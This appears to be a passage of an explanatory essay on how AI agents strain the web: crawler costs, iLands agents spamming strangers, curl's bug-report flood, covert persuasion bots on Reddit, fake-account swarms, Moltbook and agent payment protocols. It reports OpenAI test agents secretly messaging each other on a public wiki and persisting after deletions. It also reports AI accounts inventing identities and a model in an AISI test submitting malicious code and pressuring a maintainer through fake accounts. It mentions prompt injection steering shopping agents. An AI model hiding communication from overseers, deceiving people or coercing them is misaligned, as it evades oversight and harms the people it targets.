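Some website owners would rather charge for access than block anyone. The Wikimedia Foundation sells faster, high-volume access through its Wikimedia Enterprise service, whose customers include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* notes that the financial terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fees cover the cost of scraping. The deals also don't stop companies from scraping for free.

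Small sites cannot negotiate with every AI company, so in July 2025 Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, which charges crawlers automatically. When a crawler requests a priced page, it receives the error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price. If the crawler's operator has agreed to pay, the crawler can repeat the request and get the page, and Cloudflare passes the money to the site's owner.

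A low price would cover the servers. In the earlier example, a tenth of a cent per page would cover the bots' $2,232 bill even if they paid for only a quarter of the pages they loaded. Collecting the money is harder, because owners cannot bill a bot that passes as a person. This is one reason people are now working on cryptographic signatures that would identify bots.

Charging per fetch also undercounts how often AI services use a page. If a service reuses one shared copy of a page for 30 minutes before fetching it again, it fetches the page at most 48 times a day. At one cent per fetch, the owner earns at most 48 cents a day from that service, even if the page helps answer 48,000 questions.

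The owner may also be losing readers. In a Pew Research Center study that *terms.txt* cites, Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when it did not. A fee that pays for the servers may not replace the advertising revenue those readers would have brought in. There is still little public evidence on whether charging works, partly because of undisclosed licence fees. It seems most likely to work for owners whose material AI companies often need in its latest version and can't get elsewhere.

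### Who loses when open sites close

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from the best-maintained sites in common training collections that was covered by robots.txt limits on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than a quarter, according to *terms.txt*. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) likens the pressure on web archives, Wikipedia and open research to enclosure, the fencing-off of common land.

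Large AI companies can pay for access or find ways around a block, but many others who use automated reading cannot. Tori Noble, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, gives the examples of journalists, researchers who investigate discrimination, price-comparison services and the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of websites. Noble accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, but argues that rules against scraping also threaten the work of these groups.

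People who rely on AI answers may also be worse off. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable websites barred at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with about 9% of misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys the file would lose access to a larger share of reputable sites than of misinformation sites.

Closing Wikipedia to bulk copying would also weaken a check on the foundation that runs it. In a reply to Mueller and colleagues, HaeB stresses the "right to fork", which lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and run it elsewhere if its owners start to abuse their position. HaeB believes this threat is a major reason Wikipedia still has no advertisements.

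## What happens when agents can write to anyone?

An agent with an email account can write to almost anyone, and it can also fill in contact forms and edit public pages. Unwanted messages use up the time of the people who read them, whereas scraping mostly uses up a website's computing power, which the owner can buy more of.

### The arithmetic of spam

Spam is profitable when p × v > c, where p is the chance that a message leads to a sale, v is what the sale earns and c is the cost of sending the message. Suppose a message costs a hundredth of a cent and a sale earns $20. The sender breaks even if one recipient in 200,000 buys. If each recipient takes three seconds to delete the message, that one sale uses up about 167 hours of other people's time. The sender can ignore those hours because only the recipients lose them.

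AI agents can make personal pitches profitable at response rates that previously worked only for bulk messages that were nearly all alike. A personal pitch might take someone ten minutes to research and write. If that time is worth $5 and each sale earns $20, one recipient in four has to buy for the sender to break even. If an agent can write a similar pitch for one cent, the sender breaks even when one recipient in 2,000 buys.

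Personalized emails from agents take longer to dismiss than ordinary spam. Most people can delete an advertisement for pills at a glance, but they may need 30 seconds to work out that an email about their own research comes from an agent looking for money.

### What agents change

In September 2026 Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received an email about the poem on the newsletter's "page not found" screen. The poem repeats a myth about the origin of the error code 404. The sender, an AI agent using the name Leo Ashford, corrected the mistake and offered to do similar research for a fee, as Smith recounts in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). The agent came from iLands, a platform whose agents look for paid work. An older spam script couldn't have found the error in the poem.

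Other agents have written to argue with their recipients. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) reports that an agent called Kudzu emailed the technology site 404 Media to dispute an article. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent that had been reading websites' sign-up forms.

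Agents can also keep a conversation going. In older email scams, a person usually had to take over when somebody replied, so each reply took some of the scammer's time. An agent can answer everyone who replies and write again to everyone who doesn't.

Opening accounts is still harder for agents than writing emails. iLands boasted in August that more than 700 of its agents had accounts on X, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*. But another of its agents asked 404 Media to pay $300 for a story about failing to open accounts on Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon.

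Moderators have also relied on most spammers not bothering to appeal. If a platform bans a thousand accounts, an agent could appeal every ban with a different plausible explanation. Staff who spent five minutes on each appeal would need about 83 hours to read them all.

### iLands

People who use iLands set up an agent and pay for the computing it needs. In theory, the agent earns more than it costs. The founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the finances in a post on X that Smith reproduced. Each agent has a balance of tokens and spends some whenever it does anything. About 1,000 tokens pay for a dollar of computing, and a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000. By Tang's count, more than 27,000 agents were on the platform, each spending an average of about 230 tokens a day. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters a reversible pause called "Deep Rest". At the time, 173 agents were in that state.

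Many of the other agents were emailing strangers. The news site Futurism received more than a dozen of their emails in the six weeks before Tangermann's article of 15 September. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. It described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me", because every action drained its balance. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that agents offered 404 Media a $20 fact-check, descriptions of surveillance footage and a report on small errors in out-of-print maps.

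Smith received over a dozen pitches in three days, mostly for around $25, and found them insulting because Smith is a freelancer who needs the same work. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received about 40 in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most asked for money in some way.

The emails to Sebo show why limiting how many emails each agent can send may not help much. One polite email to a professor is not unusual, but if 40 agents search for someone interested in AI consciousness, many of them will find the same professor. Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering rate limits and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person.

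In December, Koebler was still getting several of these emails a day and had deliberately not unsubscribed (*Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, 2026). By then, many of the agents were trying to sell articles about their own failure. One asked for $600 for a piece about working "a news beat for 78 days" and making nothing. Another offered a story about 24 agent-run shops that had made no sales.

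Nobody outside the company knows how many emails the agents send. If each of the 27,000 agents sent one a day and each email took 30 seconds to read, reading them would take 225 hours of other people's time every day. Running the agents costs about $6,200 a day in total, or 23 cents per agent. At $30 an hour, the time spent reading one email would be worth 25 cents, slightly more than it costs to run an agent for a whole day.

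To cover $6,200 a day with $25 jobs, the agents would need about 250 paying customers daily, or one for every 109 emails. By their own accounts, they had far fewer. These accounts are weak evidence, since an agent with plenty of customers would have less reason to write to journalists about having none. But Koebler found little sign of a market for the work.

Ordinary spammers stop when they lose money. But on iLands, the starting balance alone could keep an average agent running for 13 to 43 days, and Tang said the company was covering much of the cost. An owner who pays the full 23 cents a day spends $84 a year, which is cheap for a hobby. The owner of Kudzu, the agent that wrote to dispute an article, had spent $147.17 on computing and earned nothing. Agents can therefore keep sending unprofitable spam for as long as their owners or investors find it interesting.

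### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

Much of the work that AI creates for other people arrives through channels those people set up to receive it. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It is part of most phones, cars and televisions, and its developers estimate that it has about 30 billion installations worldwide. Like many software projects, curl used to offer a bug bounty, which is a payment to people who find security flaws.

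In September 2025, curl received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. Seven experienced maintainers handled them. Assessing each report took hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

AI made it easy to report an invented flaw in the hope of a reward. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides by Stenberg, dissects one such report. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the technical evidence was made up, but a maintainer still had to check all of it. The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. It blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

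The invented reports soon stopped being a problem. Removing the reward probably helped, but AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, and it is hard to know how much each contributed. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. About 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

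Better reports created more work, because a maintainer can't dismiss a plausible one without investigating it. The team has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation. By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was working on them almost every day and, in *The pressure* (2026), described his family and friends' concerns about his health.

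The pace rose again in October, to about ten new reports a day over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours a report, ten a day would take a seven-person team 280 hours a week, or 40 hours each, leaving them no time to develop the program.

People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything that involves AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg answers that these reports are "typically accurate and correct", though much too long, and that a real flaw endangers users no matter who or what found it. An attacker with the same tools could find it too.

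Since 26 October, curl has instead handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, but says the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage.

### When the reports are mostly right

At the end of October, curl's maintainers joined a free scanning service from Anthropic, which uses its AI models to look for flaws in open-source software. On 5 November a single automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

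| Verdict | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The one incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed fixing. Eleven of those problems were still unfixed after nearly two weeks. Many involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try, and Stenberg suggested that curl might leave the service if the findings remained so minor.

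The scanning service grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. By October its models had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck was its human capacity to check findings. The security firm VulnCheck argues that the new service moves that checking to the maintainers.

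VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws, which listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, or about one fix for every 23 reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In roughly two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

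The record probably understates how much maintainers have repaired. Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That was nearly three times the earlier figure, but only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the public record also leaves out whatever Glasswing's corporate partners find and repair in their own software. Cornelißen thinks some of VulnCheck's criticism is justified but says Anthropic's numbers don't support all of it.

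EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, so a low repair rate doesn't mean that the findings are false. But a finding can be technically correct and still not be worth the time of curl's maintainers. With enough computing power, a company can produce thousands of such findings without adding to the number of people who know each program well enough to judge them.

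### Courts have to read everything

A software project can at least change its rules, but some public bodies, such as German social courts, have to consider whatever people send them. In the study by Schmitz and colleagues, these courts blamed AI-written claims for most of their 55% rise in caseload. If a court could just keep up before such a rise and had the same staff afterwards, it would end the year with about 35% of the new cases undecided and carry that backlog into the next year.

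The court can't treat the extra cases as spam, because the only way to find out which claims have merit is to examine them.

### The posts on DseWiki

Agents can also flood a website without trying to reach its readers. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board while the company was testing them. They made more than 15,000 edits, or about 250 a day, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). A volunteer who spent 30 seconds on each edit would need more than 125 hours to look at them all.

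The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, but the agents tried to keep going. The activity later stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who investigated took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the posts and shut the agents down.

The public learned of the incident only on 4 September, when Reuters reported it. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the posts in a report that Willison (2026) discusses in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. The posts had been on a public website all along, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

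Volunteers soon began searching for similar posts elsewhere. They traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, and many remain unconfirmed.

The agents on DseWiki were not selling anything, so a lack of customers could not discourage them. A small or abandoned site also has trouble noticing such a flood, since it may have only a few volunteers who check it occasionally.

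### Can filters beat spam again?

Email providers have largely defeated spam before, as Koebler acknowledges, and iLands offers some evidence that they can do so again. Some of its agents complained in their emails that most spam filters stopped them. All the pitches Smith described came from the same domain, iLands.app, so an email provider could block them with a single rule, however personal the wording.

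An agent that writes from its owner's usual email address is harder to block, because blocking that address would also stop the owner's genuine messages. Filters also look for identical texts and sudden bursts of mail, and an agent that sends a few different messages a day produces neither. A filter that stops 99% of unwanted messages also lets more through as volume grows, from one a day when 100 arrive to 100 a day when 10,000 arrive. To let through only one of those 10,000, it would have to stop 99.99%, and it would then probably block more genuine messages.

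Recipients can use AI too. A model that reads incoming mail could discard most messages asking for $20 before anyone sees them, and wrongly discarding a stranger's sales pitch does little harm. This may well be enough for ordinary email, particularly if a charge for sending or stricter anti-spam rules reduced the volume.

Filtering is much less promising for security reports and court claims, where a mistake can be serious. curl's maintainers already use AI tools to review code, but Stenberg describes AI in his slides as "still weak at understanding security context". Anthropic's scanner classed all 45 of its main findings in curl as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers agreed that five were. A similarly lenient filter would have let nearly all 45 through, and a stricter one might have removed those five.

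In October curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so it slows down careful programmers too. It works only if contributors can't open more accounts.

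## Can agents pass for a crowd of people?

Like curl's limit on pull requests, most numbers people see online are useful only if each account belongs to a different person. A reader who sees a post with 2,000 likes takes the number as a sign that many people reached the same opinion separately, but in a fake-account attack, many of those likes can come from accounts controlled by a single attacker.

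Whether reviewers judge independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose 101 people review a kettle, and each has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it is good. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the manufacturer controls all 101 accounts, the reviews give only the manufacturer's opinion.

### How five votes can move a list

Forged votes have the most effect when they come early. Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, appear on a forum at the same time. Each hour, 1,000 people see the top post and 100 see the one below it, and one in ten of the people who see either post votes for it. If someone immediately uses five accounts to vote for B, B moves to the top and gets about 100 genuine votes in the first hour, while A gets about 10.

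After five hours, B has 505 votes and A has 50. All but five of B's votes came from real people, so deleting the fake ones then would still leave B with 500. Even if readers liked A twice as much as B, A would have only 100 votes. A forum can weaken the effect by hiding scores at first or showing new posts in random order, but any list that puts popular things on top has this problem to some degree.

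Scripts could always cast votes on a forum, but they were much worse at the other things people do there, such as answering a question or keeping up a personality for months. An account that only votes looks suspicious.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-known test of AI accounts among real people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then mark replies they find convincing with a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly answered posts with comments written by language models.

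The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. One model selected posts it could answer without recent news. For some posts, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 contributions. The system then wrote 16 possible replies, and a judge model compared them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

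| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

The profiles made no clear difference, which fits a later study. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters with facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate, rather than with psychological techniques.

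The gap between AI and people is probably smaller than the table shows. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478 of them, because the posters had deleted the rest. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. A delta also doesn't show that the person who gave it still held the new opinion a week later.

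The accounts also lied about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that in 43% of them the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The forum's moderators listed accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). People might also win more deltas if they invented their credentials this freely.

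The comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied were spread over 1,515 discussions, so almost every discussion had only one of them. The experiment therefore tested whether a single AI stranger can win an argument, not whether many AI accounts can create a false impression of agreement.

The draft says no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 kept posting. Together they wrote 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000, so they caused no noticeable burst of activity.

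Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers did not tell the moderators about the study until March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April.

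The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The persuasion figures therefore come from a withdrawn draft and will probably never go through peer review.

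### From one account to a swarm

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) gives the fullest account of how AI could imitate a crowd. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

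A single operator might run thousands of such personas. The agents would find online communities and learn what their members believe, then join several of them, make the same claim in terms that suit each one, and like each other's posts. Someone who saw the claim in a parenting group, a football forum and the comments on a local news story would reasonably think it was widely held. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does. Some readers would therefore adopt the claim and repeat it alongside the agents. The agents would also track which wording worked best and use more of it.

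Older fake-account networks are easier to catch because their accounts behave too much alike to be independent. If each agent has its own slang, opinions and posting times, much of that evidence disappears. More sensitive detectors would help, but they would also silence some genuine campaigners, because real protest campaigns produce bursts of similar posts too.

The article shows that many of the parts exist, but it has no new data and does not document a swarm with all these abilities. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that crawlers will feed them to language models. Schroeder and colleagues predict damage to democracy, but they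 describe the ways it could happen as "conditional claims that may materialize". They expect more harm on platforms that reward engagement regardless of who produces it.

### A forum full of agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum that works like Reddit but allows only AI agents to post and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. Moltbook shows what a very large number of agents do when they have accounts and votes, but not how well they deceive people, because they had no reason to pretend to be human.

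Moltbook's membership figures were misleading from the start. It reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped one person from registering thousands with a script. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by early October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

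A few accounts produced much of the content. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that over 60 days, the busiest 1% of agents wrote 32% of the posts, while 29% of agents posted only once. Comments were even more concentrated in the early data. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of them. These accounts commented on the same posts in rapid succession, so the study concludes that one person controlled all four. Varied text is weak evidence that accounts are independent, because one operator can easily produce it with a language model. The four accounts' comments were more varied than those of a typical account.

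Many agents didn't vary their words. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51% of comments were exact copies of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. An ordinary spam filter could remove these copies.

Some of the apparent agents on Moltbook were people. The journalist Reece Rogers described in *Wired* in February how a person could join and post by copying the commands that agents use. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to be easy for language models but to take people too long to solve, though a person can ask an AI to solve it. Even when an agent wrote a post, its owner may have told it what to say. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public data alone cannot show how much of the activity came from human prompting.

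In bulk, the agents' activity on Moltbook looks much like people's. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted most of the comments, as on Reddit, and that a ten-hour-old post gained comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, as on Twitter. A platform that looked only for unnatural overall patterns could therefore miss a crowd of agents. The clearest difference was in the votes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. This difference might help platforms detect agents that vote as they normally would, but an operator who knew about it could tell its agents to vote more.

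### X's campaign against chatbots

Platforms built for people have found large numbers of fake accounts, mostly run for money. In July 2026 the social network X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. In posts collected in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said most of the accounts posted "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence" to attract followers and then get paid promotion deals from AI companies. Bier estimated that 99.99% of spam on X is about money.

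X had already tried to block the easiest way to automate replies. Since February, programs using its official interface have been able to reply only to people who mention or quote their account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The July removals suggest that many operators found another way. One spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier said X now takes 12 to 18 hours to respond, and that the same problem would have lasted for months under the company's previous owners. Some spammers used X's own chatbot, Grok, to write their replies.

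Fast enforcement also catches human users. One user reported that X had flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review. Others thought X had removed too few accounts, and one wrote that it felt as if there were "millions more left", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

X allows some automated accounts. In August it began letting companies build chatbots that answer their customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). A customer who writes to a company's chatbot doesn't mistake it for another member of the public.

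### AI music on Deezer

On a music service, each play can move a song up a chart and earns the song's owner some money, so faking plays earns money directly. The streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day as of October 2026, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days these tracks made up more than half of all uploads, but they accounted for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent.

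If the same proportion still applied in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Making the tracks doesn't require an agent, and neither does faking the plays, which a script can do. But Deezer's figures show that a large amount of material can have a small audience. This is partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and doesn't recommend them, so uploading more of them doesn't put them in front of more listeners.

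### How many people does a fake crowd reach?

Political campaigns that use fake accounts have often had the same trouble finding an audience. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study that found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and that detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026), X announced in August 2026 that it had found a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, posted against AI data centres.

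Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on human staff, who were expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI removes those limits. AI does remove them for writing posts, but an agent still has to get people to read what it writes. Two methods are already common: using fake votes to push a post up a list, as in the earlier example, and replying to a popular post from a fake account to reach that post's audience. Automated replies often appeared within seconds of popular posts on X before it restricted them in February.

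A small fake crowd can also be effective where few real people take part. If a product has 40 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, 20 fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4. With 4,000 reviews, the same change takes 2,000 fakes. A parish council's consultation or a little-known software project usually has few participants too, and it rarely has staff who look for fake accounts.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, no harm resulted.

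The evidence that AI crowds can change public opinion on a national scale is still weak, though small groups and individuals have more reason to worry. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person would make crowds harder to fake in both cases, but it could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous.

Fake accounts can do harm without persuading anyone. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes her post. The 13 accounts that survived had written only about one in 500 of the forum's daily comments, but members had no way to tell which comments were theirs.

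## What goes wrong when agents buy, sell and book?

Most agent visits to websites involve only reading or comparing. When an agent buys or books something, a mistake can make someone lose money or a place, and that person is not always the one the agent is acting for.

### Following one purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes once they cost less than $100. The agent may misread the request, for example by assuming the wrong size or ignoring the delivery charge when the user meant $100 in total. When it compares shops, some pages may contain fake reviews or a prompt injection that steers agents towards a worse deal. Even if the agent finds the right shoes, it may buy them from a fraudster who has copied a well-known shop's name and photographs.

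Paying can go wrong too. If the shop's confirmation page fails to load, the agent may not know whether the order went through. It could buy a second pair by trying again, or leave the user with none by giving up. Weeks later, the user may see the charge on a card statement and tell the bank they never approved it. The bank then has to find out whether a thief used the card or the agent misunderstood its instructions.

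When people shop for themselves, a click on "buy" is fairly good evidence of what they want. An agent's click shows only what the agent chose, so payment companies are developing ways to record what the user authorised.

### How the payment schemes work

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It later released version 0.2, which lets agents pay while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for sign-in standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). In April 2026 the alliance announced that it would draw on AP2 and a similar scheme from Mastercard to write common standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

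AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. The signature lets others check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has changed it since. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A user who is present can simply approve the finished order. For a purchase in the user's absence, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a longer process:

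1. The agent turns the request into limits, such as a list of acceptable products and shops and a maximum price.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows these limits to the user, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. This creates "open" mandates, which should expire as soon as is practical.
3. The agent finds an order that seems to fit, and the shop signs a description of it.
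4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order and sends them along with the open ones.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the limits and issues a payment token. The shop checks the order. Both must use ordinary code for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The closed mandates also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's signed order. If anyone changes the price or the product afterwards, the code no longer matches.

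In one of AP2's examples, the user allows one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The shop has to reject an order that includes both pairs of shoes or leaves out the socks. To prevent duplicate orders, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. An agent that got a blank confirmation page would therefore have to wait. But a faulty agent could break this rule unless the payment company also kept track of earlier attempts.

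Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, creates a similar chain of signatures from the card provider to the user to the agent. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a user's permission for an agent to shop on its own is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final approval of a purchase is valid for about five minutes.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent visiting a shop, while x402 lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, distinguishes both from Mastercard's scheme, which covers whether the cardholder authorised the agent. Because x402 covers only how the agent pays, an x402 payment alone is poor evidence of what the user asked for, but AP2 can use x402 to move the money and keep its own mandates as the record.

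### What a signed record cannot prove

AP2 leaves the first step, working out what the user wants, to the agent. If the agent writes down the wrong size and the user approves it without noticing, the record will show that the user authorised that size.

Some requests are also hard to turn into limits. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the number and price, but someone has to decide which seats count as close. Under AP2's standard limits, the agent would have to list acceptable tickets before the user signed, perhaps before the seating plan was public.

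Mastercard's draft has a similar weakness. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant, but not the product's name, brand, colour or size, which are included only for information. Shoes in the wrong colour could pass these checks if they came from the right shop at an acceptable price, unless the user's limits named the exact product.

A shop's signature shows what it offered, but not that the shoes are genuine or that it will send them. The record also can't show that the agent chose well. An agent with a $100 limit may pay $99 for shoes that cost $70 elsewhere, perhaps because of a prompt injection, and still have a valid mandate. This gap is real, though Pico, whose company sells a way to rate agents' behaviour, has a commercial reason to stress it.

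Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), is more optimistic in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promising a clear audit trail that will help resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The trail should help a bank when a customer falsely denies approving a purchase or a thief has used the card. But both AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave dispute handling to others. If the agent misunderstood and everyone else followed the rules, the record would show what happened without settling who is liable.

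### The Magentic Marketplace experiment

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University tested how well agents choose when other agents are selling. They simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with an agent representing each invented customer and business. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

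Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase by the formula

utility = value × fit − price

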